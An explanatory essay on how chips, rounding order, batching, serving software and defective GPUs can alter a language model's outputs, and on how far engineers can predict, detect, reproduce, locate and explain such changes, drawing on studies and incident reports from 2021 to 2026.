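# Can new hardware or added components change an AI system's behaviour in ways its designers cannot trace?

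## What counts as a change, and what it means to trace one

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in everyday use combines a trained model, which is a very large collection of numbers, with the chips that do the arithmetic, the programs that pass work to those chips, and additions such as standing instructions, a memory or a web search tool. Operators often change the parts around the model by buying newer chips, updating a program or connecting another tool. The question is whether such a change can alter the system's behaviour in ways its designers cannot trace.

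Many engineers would expect the answer to be no, because a program should compute the same function on any machine that runs it correctly. A new machine should therefore affect the program's speed and cost but not its output.

### Why the same program should give the same answer

Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964) stated the expectation exactly in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*. They described a line of six computers that differed in performance by a factor of fifty but had to run the same programs. They called the models "strictly program compatible", meaning that a valid program that runs on configuration A will also run on configuration B, provided that its logic does not depend implicitly on execution time and that B has at least the storage, devices and optional features the program requires. This guarantee did not cover programs that broke the rules of the programming manual. They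 wrote that the aim became conceivable once designers recognised that a computer's logical structure, as the programmer sees it, differs from its physical structure, as the engineer sees it.

Philosophers of computing state the same idea in terms of specifications. A specification is a written statement of what a system should do and how to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* follows the philosopher Raymond Turner, for whom a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", meaning that if the two differ, the artefact is wrong and its makers must repair it. A program is in turn a specification for the machine that runs it, so a machine that departs from the program is malfunctioning. Such specifications abstract from the substrate, the physical hardware, because many different arrangements of circuits can satisfy them. *Software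 in the natural world* (2024) treats this relative independence from the hardware as a key feature of software.

All this assumes that the specification gives exactly one result for every operation and that the machine conforms to it. It also assumes that the program doesn't rely on anything outside the specification, such as timing, and that nothing else changes along with the machine. IBM could secure the first condition because it controlled the whole line. Every model that offered floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of computing with fractions, carried it out identically.

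The assumption is weaker outside a single maker's product line. A compiler turns the text of a program into instructions for a chip. In *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, Monniaux (2008) called it a myth that a program which obeys the C language standard must give identical results when different standard-compliant compilers translate it for the same platform. He argued that the results depend on the hardware in combination with the compiler, the libraries and the other software around it. Lower levels of the system settle the details that a specification leaves out, and they don't always do so in the same way.

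### A language model and its configuration

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model uses the text so far and its weights, the numbers fixed in training, to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs of a model on the same question, with the same weights, in which rounding differences changed the probabilities of the next token. At one point in the answer, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the first run continues with "know" and the second with "have", and the rest of the two answers can then differ. Random sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities.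 A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

Between the model and the chip lies the serving software. It includes the compiler, the numerical routines, the sampler that picks each token, the batching that groups several users' requests for joint processing, and the routing that sends each request to a particular server. A component is any part that someone adds to a trained model. Examples are an adapter (a small set of extra weights), a system prompt (instructions that precede the user's text), a memory, a filter or a tool. The output of the whole system is then

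y = f(x; weights, hardware, serving software, components)

where x is the user's input and y is the output. Everything after the semicolon is the configuration, with settings such as temperature counted under serving software.

The formula is useful only if its later terms sometimes affect the output, and if fixing all the terms fixes the output. *DiFR* (2025), which is about checking which model a provider really runs, gives reason to think both are true. Numerical routines designed to be reproducible give identical results whenever the model, the software implementation and the device stay fixed, so a checker can rerun the model and compare the results. Real deployments often mix several chip types and implementations, and this comparison then fails.

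The specification usually describes only f(x; weights). People speak of "the model" as having certain abilities and faults, and they expect these to hold wherever it runs. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic serves its Claude models on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and explicitly aims to give users responses of the same quality on each.

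In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 gave degraded answers to some requests for 56.5 hours, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. A rollout of new serving software caused the problem, and Anthropic ended it by restoring the earlier version.

### Change, chance and old behaviour

Let c be the configuration before an alteration and c′ the configuration after it. The behaviour has changed if f(x; c) differs from f(x; c′) for some input x. With random sampling, the same input can give different text each time. In that case, the behaviour has changed if, for some x, the probability of some output differs between c and c′.

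Chance can also look like a change to a user, when the configuration has stayed the same but the sampler has drawn an unlikely token. When complaints about Claude began in early August 2025, Anthropic found the first reports hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Reading the token probabilities directly is more sensitive than reading the text, because a probability can move by several points without altering the text. An unlucky draw can also alter the text when the probabilities haven't moved. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies variation in token probabilities instead of in the generated answers.

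The other look-alike is a behaviour the system had all along. Suppose an operator connects a calendar tool, users begin to ask about time zones, and the system answers wrongly. If the earlier configuration gives the same wrong answers to the same questions, only x is new. The test for both look-alikes is to run the old and new configurations on the same inputs, many times each, which is possible only if someone has kept the old configuration working.

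Training may put a tendency in the weights that cannot show in the system's behaviour until a new tool is added. This mixed case counts as a change by the definition above, because the old configuration could not have produced the output. An engineer looking for the cause can fairly name either the weights or the tool.

Not every change is a fault. In *BMOA*, a study of numerical differences that compilers introduce, Jiang, Hossain and colleagues (2026) worked through a sum for which a strictly compiled program returned 61 and an optimised one returned 992. A reference calculation at much higher precision gave 1952, so the optimised program differed from the baseline but was more accurate. The study therefore uses separate evidence for three claims: that the output differs from a named baseline, that a certain kind of compiler behaviour caused the difference, and that the result became more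 or less accurate. The study covered small numerical programs and no language models, but the same distinction applies to an AI system, where evidence that answers differ after an upgrade does not by itself show that the upgrade made them worse.

### Five tasks under one word

To "trace" a change can mean to predict it, detect it, reproduce it, locate its cause, or explain how the cause produced it. For example, if a car pulls to the left after a garage fits two new front tyres, detecting the pull is different from locating its cause.

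| Task | The car | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Before returning the keys, the mechanic warns that the car will pull to the left | Before an update, engineers state which answers it will alter |
| Detect | The driver notices the pull | A test or a user's report shows that answers differ from earlier ones |
| Reproduce | The mechanic drives the same road and feels the pull again | Engineers obtain the altered answer again when they want it |
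| Locate | The mechanic swaps the front tyres, and the pull moves to the right: the cause is in a tyre | Engineers find the part of the configuration whose reversal removes the difference |
| Explain | The tyre is slightly cone-shaped, and a cone rolls in a curve | Engineers show, step by step, how that part led to the altered answer |

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. The mechanic can fix the pull by fitting another tyre and never learn about the cone. A mechanic who has seen the same brand fail ten times can predict the pull without knowing why it happens. If the car pulls only on some mornings, the driver may detect a pull that the garage can never reproduce.

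Anthropic's account of its faults in 2025 contains most of these combinations. In December 2024 its engineers found that the version of Claude running on Google's chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when greedy decoding should choose that token. They located the fault in one implementation and patched around it. They did not learn the cause until August 2025, when they found that operations that should have ranked the same token first were running at different numerical precisions.

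The engineers then removed the old patch on 26 August because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. They did not predict that this would expose users to a separate fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which the patch had been hiding. Detection was also poor. The company's routine evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

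Reproducing the newly exposed fault was the hardest part, because it came and went with unrelated circumstances, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it there despite extensive investigation. The engineers still withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4, which was a sensible precaution but left open whether that model had ever had the fault. Monniaux described the same problem on a smaller scale in 2008. On some processors, adding an instruction that only logs a value can change the final result, so trying to observe a discrepancy may remove it.

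Tracing a cause is also a matter of degree. Jiang and colleagues note that existing tools can find the source lines or expressions where two results diverge. Their own method then turns one compiler behaviour on and off and checks whether the output changes. They label the cause "ambiguous" if a single switch activates several behaviours that cannot be separated, and "unknown" if no controlled comparison supports any cause. A suspicious instruction in the compiled program does not count as proof. Even a supported label names only a category of compiler behaviour, so it does not fully explain the difference.

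Neural networks, which include language models, are hard to explain for another reason. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of how code carries it out, and knowledge of one actual run, including its hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone with a network's weights and an input image can follow the response of every artificial neuron, at least in a smaller network, and still not know why the network classified the image as it did. Engineers may therefore trace a changed answer to the exact number that came out differently without being able to explain why that number affected the answer.

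### Three meanings of "cannot"

"The designers cannot trace it" may mean that no amount of effort would succeed. For digital computers, this applies to few cases, because, as Creel observes, the path a program takes can in a bare sense always be followed. The clearest exceptions concern prediction, since the only way to learn the result of some computations is to run them. Lost evidence can also prevent tracing. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment of a telescope on a balloon and corrupt the data. To trace such an error, an investigator needs to know the hardware and the state of the stored data in that run. If nobody recorded that state, later effort may not recover it.

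More often the phrase means that tracing would take too much time or effort. A person could in principle check a long computer-aided proof line by line, but Creel points out that for some programs this would take longer than a human lifetime. Testing is limited in a similar way, because engineers can try a new configuration on only a finite number of inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's dictum that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A claim that a change is untraceable means little without a stated limit on time or effort, because engineers may be able to trace in a month a change they couldn't trace in an afternoon.

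The phrase can also describe the particular people responsible. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Creel discusses, defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for understanding it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, draws a related distinction between opacity as a property of an AI system and opacity as the situation of the people who deal with it. The two need different remedies, because access, training or better records can fix a person's ignorance without changing the system.

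Anthropic's privacy rules, for example, limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, so they could not examine some of the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. Incomplete records can also leave a team without the evidence it needs. To deal with the faulty shortcut, the engineers turned to those who had developed it, who worked on the compiler rather than on Claude. A change that a model's designers cannot trace may thus be traceable by the designers of its compiler, or by both groups working together.

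## How sound hardware changes a model's answers

The two runs could have diverged at "know" and "have" without any hardware fault. Because of rounding, two chips that work as designed can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights and text. The user sees a difference only if two tokens are almost equally probable at some point in the answer.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

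A computer stores a fraction in a fixed number of binary digits, so it can represent only some numbers exactly and rounds the rest to the nearest one it can represent. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, or BF16, which keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1. Between 1 and 2, BF16 numbers are 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) apart. The gaps are much smaller closer to zero.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose exact sum is 1.0043. If a chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which BF16 can hold with almost no loss. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which lies between 1.0 and 1.0078, the nearest numbers BF16 can represent. The chip rounds up to 1.0078 because 1.0043 is above the halfway point of 1.0039.

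Now suppose the chip adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first. The result, 1.0016, is closer to 1.0 than to 1.0078, so the chip rounds it to 1.0 and the 0.0016 is lost. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0, so the final answer is 1.0.

Both answers are slightly wrong, but neither comes from a fault, because each addition returned the nearest number the computer could represent. In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but this isn't guaranteed when a computer rounds after every step.

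More digits make the discrepancy smaller. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps ten digits after the leading one, and FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps 23. The same sum comes out as follows.

| Format | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 | Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 1.0 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0078 | 1.0078 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 0.00098 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| FP32 | 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |

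Even in FP32, the order of addition can change the result. When Yuan and colleagues added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders, the sums differed in their last binary digits.

### Why two chips add in different orders

Running a language model mostly involves multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each number in the product is a long sum. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested multiplications, taken from a model with eight billion weights, in which a single sum has 14,336 terms.

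A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on a chip. The chips in these experiments are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain many processors that work at the same time. To use them all, a kernel can split a long sum into segments, one per processor, and then add up the subtotals. The number of segments determines which numbers are added together first, and therefore how the total is rounded. When Cooper and colleagues computed the same sums in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 segments, they got five different results for each of six matrix shapes.

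The fastest number of segments depends on the chip. Cooper and colleagues applied a common rule, which fits the number of segments to the number of streaming multiprocessors, to three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 (108 multiprocessors), L40S (142) and H100 (114). For the same multiplication, the rule gave 2 segments on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100.

Chip makers' kernel libraries have their own selection rules and need not select the same kernel on two different chips. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test cases with NVIDIA's library computing in FP32. The A100 and the L40S disagreed in all seven, while the A100 and the H100 disagreed in only four. They attribute the three cases of agreement to coincidence, because the library happened to select the same kernel for both chips.

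A new chip can also change a result when the kernel stays the same, because the circuits differ. Recent GPUs contain tensor cores, units that multiply and add small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Their internal rounding varies between generations, and NVIDIA does not document it. When Cooper and colleagues ran one fixed kernel on tensor cores, the A100 and L40S gave the same result in all nine test cases, and the H100's result differed from theirs every time. The A100 and L40S use the same instruction for this arithmetic, while the H100 uses a different one. When the same kernel used the GPUs' ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published standard to the last bit, all three chips gave the same result in every case.

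IBM avoided this problem in the 1960s by making floating-point arithmetic identical across its whole line of computers. A language model's specification defines the matrix product to compute but not the order of addition, so all three GPUs satisfy it.

### Why other people's requests matter

The order of addition can also change on a single chip. Servers batch requests so that they can read the weights from memory once for many requests instead of once for each. The batch size changes the shape of the matrices, and for a different shape the software may use a different kernel or split the sum into a different number of segments. One user's result may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

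Thinking Machines Lab set out this explanation in September 2025, in an article called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. According to the article, answers vary because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes its case against an older explanation, that answers vary because processors finish in an unpredictable order. That order matters only if a kernel adds subtotals as they arrive, using an operation called an atomic add, and the article says that one pass through a typical language model usually contains no atomic adds. It adds that services running on ordinary processors or on Google's chips have the same problem.

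The experiments of Cooper and colleagues bear on both explanations. In 15 of their 18 tests, a kernel with atomic adds returned a different result on each of 50 runs, so the older explanation describes a real effect in kernels that use them. They also tested NVIDIA's standard library. At 11 of the 12 batch sizes they tried, a request's result in the batch differed from its result when processed alone.

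These differences can change the text of a model's answers. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of questions, always on the same GPU and with greedy decoding. They changed only the seed, the starting value for random draws, which should have no effect under greedy decoding. But in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, between 6% and 25% of the paired answers differed. The team attributes this to the make-up of the batches.

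Someone who sets the temperature to zero and asks the same question twice may therefore get two different answers. The difference looks random to the user, but the weights, the chip, the software and the batch together determine each answer. The user cannot see the batch or request the same one again.

### From a rounding difference to a different text

Whether a tiny numerical difference changes a token depends on how close the contest was. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the highest and second-highest logits at position t in the text. Cooper and colleagues call the gap between them the decision margin:

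g(t) = ℓ₁(t) − ℓ₂(t)

The margin equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A move from chip A to chip B shifts it by

Δ(t) = g_A(t) − g_B(t)

and greedy decoding takes a different token only if this shift is larger than the margin. In the first of the two runs above, "know" led "have" by a margin of about 0.125. In the second run the margin had shifted by very slightly more than that, which put "have" just ahead.

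Switching GPUs does not change most tokens. Across 2.6 million positions, the median margin between the two most probable tokens was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and a margin of 4 means that the first token is about 55 times as probable as the second. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. In BF16, the median shift between two GPUs was 0.063, which is large enough to change the most probable token at many of these positions.

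A long answer contains many such positions. If each token has a probability p of flipping, the probability that two texts of L tokens differ somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.003, roughly the rate that these BF16 measurements imply, the formula gives 45% for 200 tokens and 95% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues tested the formula against the 18 cases in which they had seen divergence. The predicted share of differing answers was typically one and a half times the measured share, which is fairly close for a calculation that treats margins and shifts as independent.

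One flipped token is enough to make two runs diverge permanently. The model uses each token it produces as part of the input for the next, so after the flip the two runs have different inputs, and their probabilities can differ by far more than a rounding error. In BF16, the outputs of two GPUs first differed after 65 to 208 tokens on average. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are at the greatest risk because their texts are long and, as Yuan and colleagues found, the two most likely tokens often have very close probabilities.

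A flip may have no effect on the answer. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "that" instead of "the" and can still reach the same answer through nearly the same reasoning. A flip can also lead the model to a different line of argument and a different answer.

### How far the answers vary

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models of seven or eight billion weights, two of them reasoning models. They ran each model in twelve configurations, varying the type of GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). They used greedy decoding, so in theory a model should have given identical text in all twelve runs. The tests included AIME'24, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems.

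The table gives results for one reasoning model on both tests and one ordinary model on MATH500. For accuracy and length, it shows the standard deviation across the twelve configurations, which measures how far the runs typically lie from their average.

| Model and test | Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), AIME'24 | Spread in accuracy, percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
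| | Spread in length, tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| | Problems on which the texts diverged | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The same model, MATH500 | Spread in accuracy, percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| | Spread in length, tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| | Problems on which the texts diverged | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary), MATH500 | Spread in accuracy, percentage points | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
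| | Spread in length, tokens | 124 | 41 | 3 |
| | Problems on which the texts diverged | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% |

The spread of 9 percentage points that the paper highlights needs careful interpretation because the test has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so the spread amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, although almost all of its outputs diverged at some point. The spread in length is harder to attribute to a small test. On the AIME problems, the same model could give answers to the same question that differed by thousands of tokens, which also changes what the answer costs and how long the user waits.

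FP32 removed most of the variation in these tests, but the paper overstates its effect by calling it near-perfect. The two reasoning models' texts still diverged in FP32 on 24% and 30% of a set of hard programming problems. The paper also gives two different figures for the reasoning model's FP32 result on MATH500, 2.2% in the main text and 5.8% in an appendix.

Yuan and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each part of the configuration. Token probabilities varied more on the A100 than on the L40S, and more with small batches than with large ones. Using four GPUs instead of two increased the variation on the L40S but not consistently on the A100. These differences did not produce a clear pattern in accuracy, because a shift in probability changes a token only when the top two candidates are close, and a changed token only sometimes changes the answer. The team did not test models with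 more than 70 billion weights, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial systems is still unknown.

### Is the difference harmless noise?

Accuracy hardly changes in results like those on MATH500, so one could argue that the differences in answers are harmless noise. Two studies from 2026 help assess that argument.

In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) tested small models that might run on board a drone and choose high-level actions, such as continuing a search or returning to base. They put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two models on an Apple Mac and on a Qualcomm circuit board of the kind a drone could carry. Each model used the same file and prompts, with matching settings, on both machines. One question was too long to run, which left 1,999.

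| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | LFM2 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed | 56 | 224 |
| Right on the Mac only | 13 | 79 |
| Right on the board only | 12 | 59 |
| Wrong on both, in different ways | 31 | 86 |
| Accuracy on the Mac | 41.10% | 69.30% |
| Accuracy on the board | 41.05% | 68.30% |

About one in nine of LFM2's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only one point because nearly as many answers became correct as became wrong. The drop could easily be due to chance.

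The individual changes were not random, however. Michelson and colleagues reran 20 of the changed questions for each model three more times on each machine, and every disagreement recurred each time. On each machine, the scores for the seven answer options did not change between runs. The two machines also disagreed when the team gave them the same token numbers, which ruled out a difference in how the software had converted the prompt into tokens.

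It is unclear how much of this is due to the chips, because the Mac and the board ran the model with different software, and the team did not trace any change to a particular kernel or rounding step. The study does show that moving a model file to another computer reliably changes some answers, which matters to someone who tests on one machine and deploys on the other.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, came closer to isolating the chip's effect. They studied how prompts, token limits and similar arrangements affect test scores, and ran one small model, tuned on data about the biology of ageing, on two types of NVIDIA GPU. The GPUs shared a chip architecture, the software environment and requests were the same, and the server ran in a mode that keeps results independent of batch size. Even so, the model's output tokens differed between the GPUs in 57.6% of the calls on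 the main test questions.

The study's conclusions held. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in any setting, and all nine statistical verdicts that Xu and Chen recomputed stayed the same. They did not recompute another ten verdicts for that model. A different model's two runs used different types of GPU, and its final answers matched on only 79.7% of 799 questions. The difference between the GPUs could explain the mismatches, but Xu and Chen did not test this.

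The two studies support the reply when it is applied to average scores, but they undermine it for single answers. A researcher comparing two clearly unequal models can ignore the chip. In the drone study, LFM2 beat Qwen2.5 by a wide margin on both machines, though a one-point drop could reverse the order of two nearly equal models. But a drone acts on one answer at a time, so correct answers to other questions do not make up for a wrong decision to fly on.

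A defender of the reply could add that an answer flips only when the model rated the alternative almost as highly. This is reasonable when the answer is a single letter. It is much weaker for a long chain of reasoning, where the near-tie may be between two unimportant words, such as "know" and "have". A model that rates those words almost equally does not necessarily rate the conclusions that follow them almost equally.

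Changing the hardware can shift a model's probabilities even when its chosen answer stays the same. Michelson and colleagues ran a third model, which returns a probability for each option, on 100 questions. It got 80 right on both machines and gave the same answer to 97. On 32 questions, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. A system that acts only when a probability exceeds 0.5 could therefore act on one machine but not on the other.

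Differences that recur this reliably also raise a security concern, because somebody could exploit them on purpose.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to compute everything in FP32. According to Yuan and colleagues, this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They therefore proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged when it was used.

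LayerCast makes flips rare, but it doesn't remove their cause, which is that the kernels add in a different order on each chip. Cooper and colleagues found that, with LayerCast, logits on the A100 matched those on the other two GPUs bit for bit at no more than 4% of positions. The differences were usually too small to flip a token, and at most 0.51% of problems diverged on any question set. More precision alone cannot bring that figure to zero, because the number of positions where the top tokens are close enough to flip shrinks only in proportion to the rounding error. Ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many flips.

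Thinking Machines Lab addressed the effect of batch size instead. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests are batched together, but matrix multiplications run about 20% slower. The kernels do not make two types of chip produce the same results, as Xu and Chen found with a batch-invariant server. LLM-42, another system from 2026 that Cooper and colleagues describe, generates text with fast ordinary kernels and periodically checks it against a slower run in a fixed order. If the two differ, it goes back and corrects the text. Only requests that need identical answers require the extra computation, but this method also works only within one type of GPU.

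Cooper and colleagues built a set of kernels called ReproFuse to get the same bits on different chips. The kernels avoid tensor cores and use only the arithmetic units that follow the published standard. They divide each sum into segments based only on the shape of the matrices, and always add the subtotals in the same order. In every test, the matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers, which make up most of the computation, gave identical results on the A100, L40S and H100.

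ReproFuse also avoids autotuning, a common step in which software tries many kernel settings on the local machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search over the same candidate settings on all three GPUs, and the chosen settings matched across the GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on the A100 changed the chosen settings for one shape, because two options were almost equally fast and small timing variations decided between them. Two identical machines with identical software can therefore run different kernels without any engineer having chosen them.

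Different settings do not always give different numbers. With ReproFuse's other rules applied, the separately tuned kernels agreed across the three GPUs on seven of the nine shapes, because most settings affect only the timing of the work, not the order of addition. But a tuner optimizes only for speed, and when Cooper and colleagues let it set the type of arithmetic as well, it selected the less precise tensor-core arithmetic in 26 of 27 cases.

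ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is itself slow, so ReproFuse is not necessarily faster than ordinary BF16. Giving up tensor cores made a typical matrix multiplication 2.4 times slower during generation and 5.6 times slower while the model processed a prompt. Fixing the settings in advance typically caused a slowdown of only 1.4%, though it reached 22% in the worst case that would occur in a real model.

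ReproFuse covers only the linear layers. The attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, still used kernels that depend on the chip. This changed a token on only one of the problems tested, and the final answer stayed the same. The team used one GPU at a time and only NVIDIA chips, so agreement between different makers' hardware is still untested.

### What engineers can trace

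Engineers who control both machines can trace much of how these differences arise. They are least able to predict them. Cooper and colleagues' formula estimates how many answers will differ, but it needs measured shifts from both chips, so it cannot be used for a chip nobody has tried. To learn which answers will change, engineers have to run the questions on both machines.

Comparing tokens or logits easily reveals changes that are easy to miss when comparing scores. In the drone study, Qwen2.5's total changed by one question even though 56 answers changed. The comparison requires identical inputs, so Cooper and colleagues had to hold constant a date that one model's prompt template inserts before they could trust their results.

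Engineers can reproduce a model's answers if the chip type, the software and the batch stay the same. Xu and Chen had to move to another GPU of the same type partway through their work. They reran 900 calls for each of three models, and every token matched. Engineers who no longer have the original GPU may soon be able to use Hawkeye, a system that imitates the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores on an ordinary processor, though about ten times more slowly. On a busy public service, engineers can't reproduce answers unless the operator has recorded the batches.

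Locating the cause requires access to the numbers inside the model. Cooper and colleagues traced the one token that still flipped under ReproFuse by comparing intermediate results on the three GPUs. Everything matched until the first attention step, where the H100's result differed from the other two by about 0.00000006. The search was feasible because their kernels had already removed the other differences. With the standard library, whenever two chips gave different results for a matrix product, at least 88% of its numbers differed, so no single number would have shown where to start looking.

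An engineer can fully explain why the token flipped by showing which sum rounded differently, how the shift grew through the later layers and why it exceeded the margin. The rounding does not explain why the model then reasons from "have" to a different conclusion, which depends on the weights.

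## Faulty chips that give wrong results without an error

Rounding makes chips give different results even when all of them work as designed. A defective chip can also return a number that would be wrong under any order of addition, without signalling an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

| Event | Is the hardware faulty? | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding difference | No | Nothing, unless someone compares two machines |
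| Crash | Sometimes | The program stops |
| Error that the hardware catches | Yes | An error report, and the program stops |
| Silent data corruption | Yes | Nothing at the time |

Two chips of the same type that run the same kernels on the same numbers in the same order should give results that match to the last bit. If the results differ, rounding cannot be the reason, and one of the chips is probably defective.

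Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) described such faults in Google's data centres in *Cores that don't count* and called the unreliable processor units "mercurial cores". Meta reported its own cases the same year in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. According to Hochschild and colleagues, both companies were finding a few such cores per several thousand machines.

The problem has grown with the chips used for AI. Meta now estimates that about one device in a thousand has a silent fault, which would mean about 16 in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), these faults caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, and Google's Gemini team reported encountering them every week or two.

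Most of the evidence comes from training, when thousands of GPUs work together for weeks to set a model's weights. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss, and the software adjusts the weights a little in that direction. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can restart.

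### Twenty-three defective GPUs

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Ten had given wrong numbers in offline tests that ran real training work. The other 13 had disrupted live training.

A quarter of the faults appeared during testing before installation. Another quarter appeared within the first two months, a further tenth within six months, and 40% around a year after installation. A GPU's error rate usually rose after its first errors. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until some calculations come out wrong. Passing a test before installation is therefore weak evidence that a chip will still calculate correctly a year later.

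Later tests often miss the faults too. Engineers normally run synthetic stress tests, such as long loops of matrix multiplications, on every GPU, but at ByteDance these missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Hardware diagnostic tools caught 30% of the confirmed cases, and a stress test called GPU-Burn caught 20%. The best offline method, a program that searches for inputs likely to expose errors, caught 37.5%.

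The tests miss faults because many appear only under particular conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried several number formats on four GPUs that had made errors in matrix multiplication. All four multiplied correctly in BF16 and FP16, but three made errors in FP32 and three in a 64-bit format. In another experiment, one GPU made errors only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. Its errors were smaller than 0.001, while another GPU's could exceed 10,000. Temperatures, clock speeds and error counters looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones.

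The fault does not always appear, even under the right conditions. When the team replayed the computations that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, but others did so in as few as 0.000001% of replays, or one in a hundred million.

### Ten runs from one checkpoint

In one case, ByteDance's engineers ran the same training job ten times on the same cluster, each time from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped suddenly in run 1 and spiked similarly in run 2. Runs 3 and 4 went smoothly. Spikes returned in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at completely different steps.

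A bug in the code typically causes a failure at the same point each time. The engineers had begun to suspect the hardware after the two smooth runs, and they grew more suspicious when the spikes moved. They stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective. If someone had changed a line of code between runs 2 and 3, the smooth runs would have looked like proof that the change had worked.

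Engineers have good reason to blame software first, because hardware faults are rare and their symptoms often look exactly like those of a bug. In another ByteDance case, a program divided each token's ID by the vocabulary size and kept the remainder, which should have ensured that the number pointed to a real entry in a table. A defective GPU computed the remainder wrongly, and the program crashed a few lines later when it looked up an entry that did not exist. The crash drew attention to the lookup code, which was correct.

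Engineers can lose days or weeks this way, and they often consider the hardware only after ruling out every software explanation. They can also mistake a software bug for a hardware fault. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study at ByteDance, describes an alarm that looked like silent data corruption but came from a bug that made the training software write data in the wrong part of memory.

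### How SDCHunter finds the chip

Zheng and colleagues built a system called SDCHunter to tell the two apart. It uses deterministic replay, which repeats a computation in such a way that every bit should match. Any mismatch points to a fault. Ordinary training does not allow this check because the order of addition can vary from run to run.

ByteDance's engineers therefore fixed the order throughout training. They recorded the random seeds, switched off autotuning and stopped the network software from changing its method of adding up gradients when a connection failed. By their own measurements, this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

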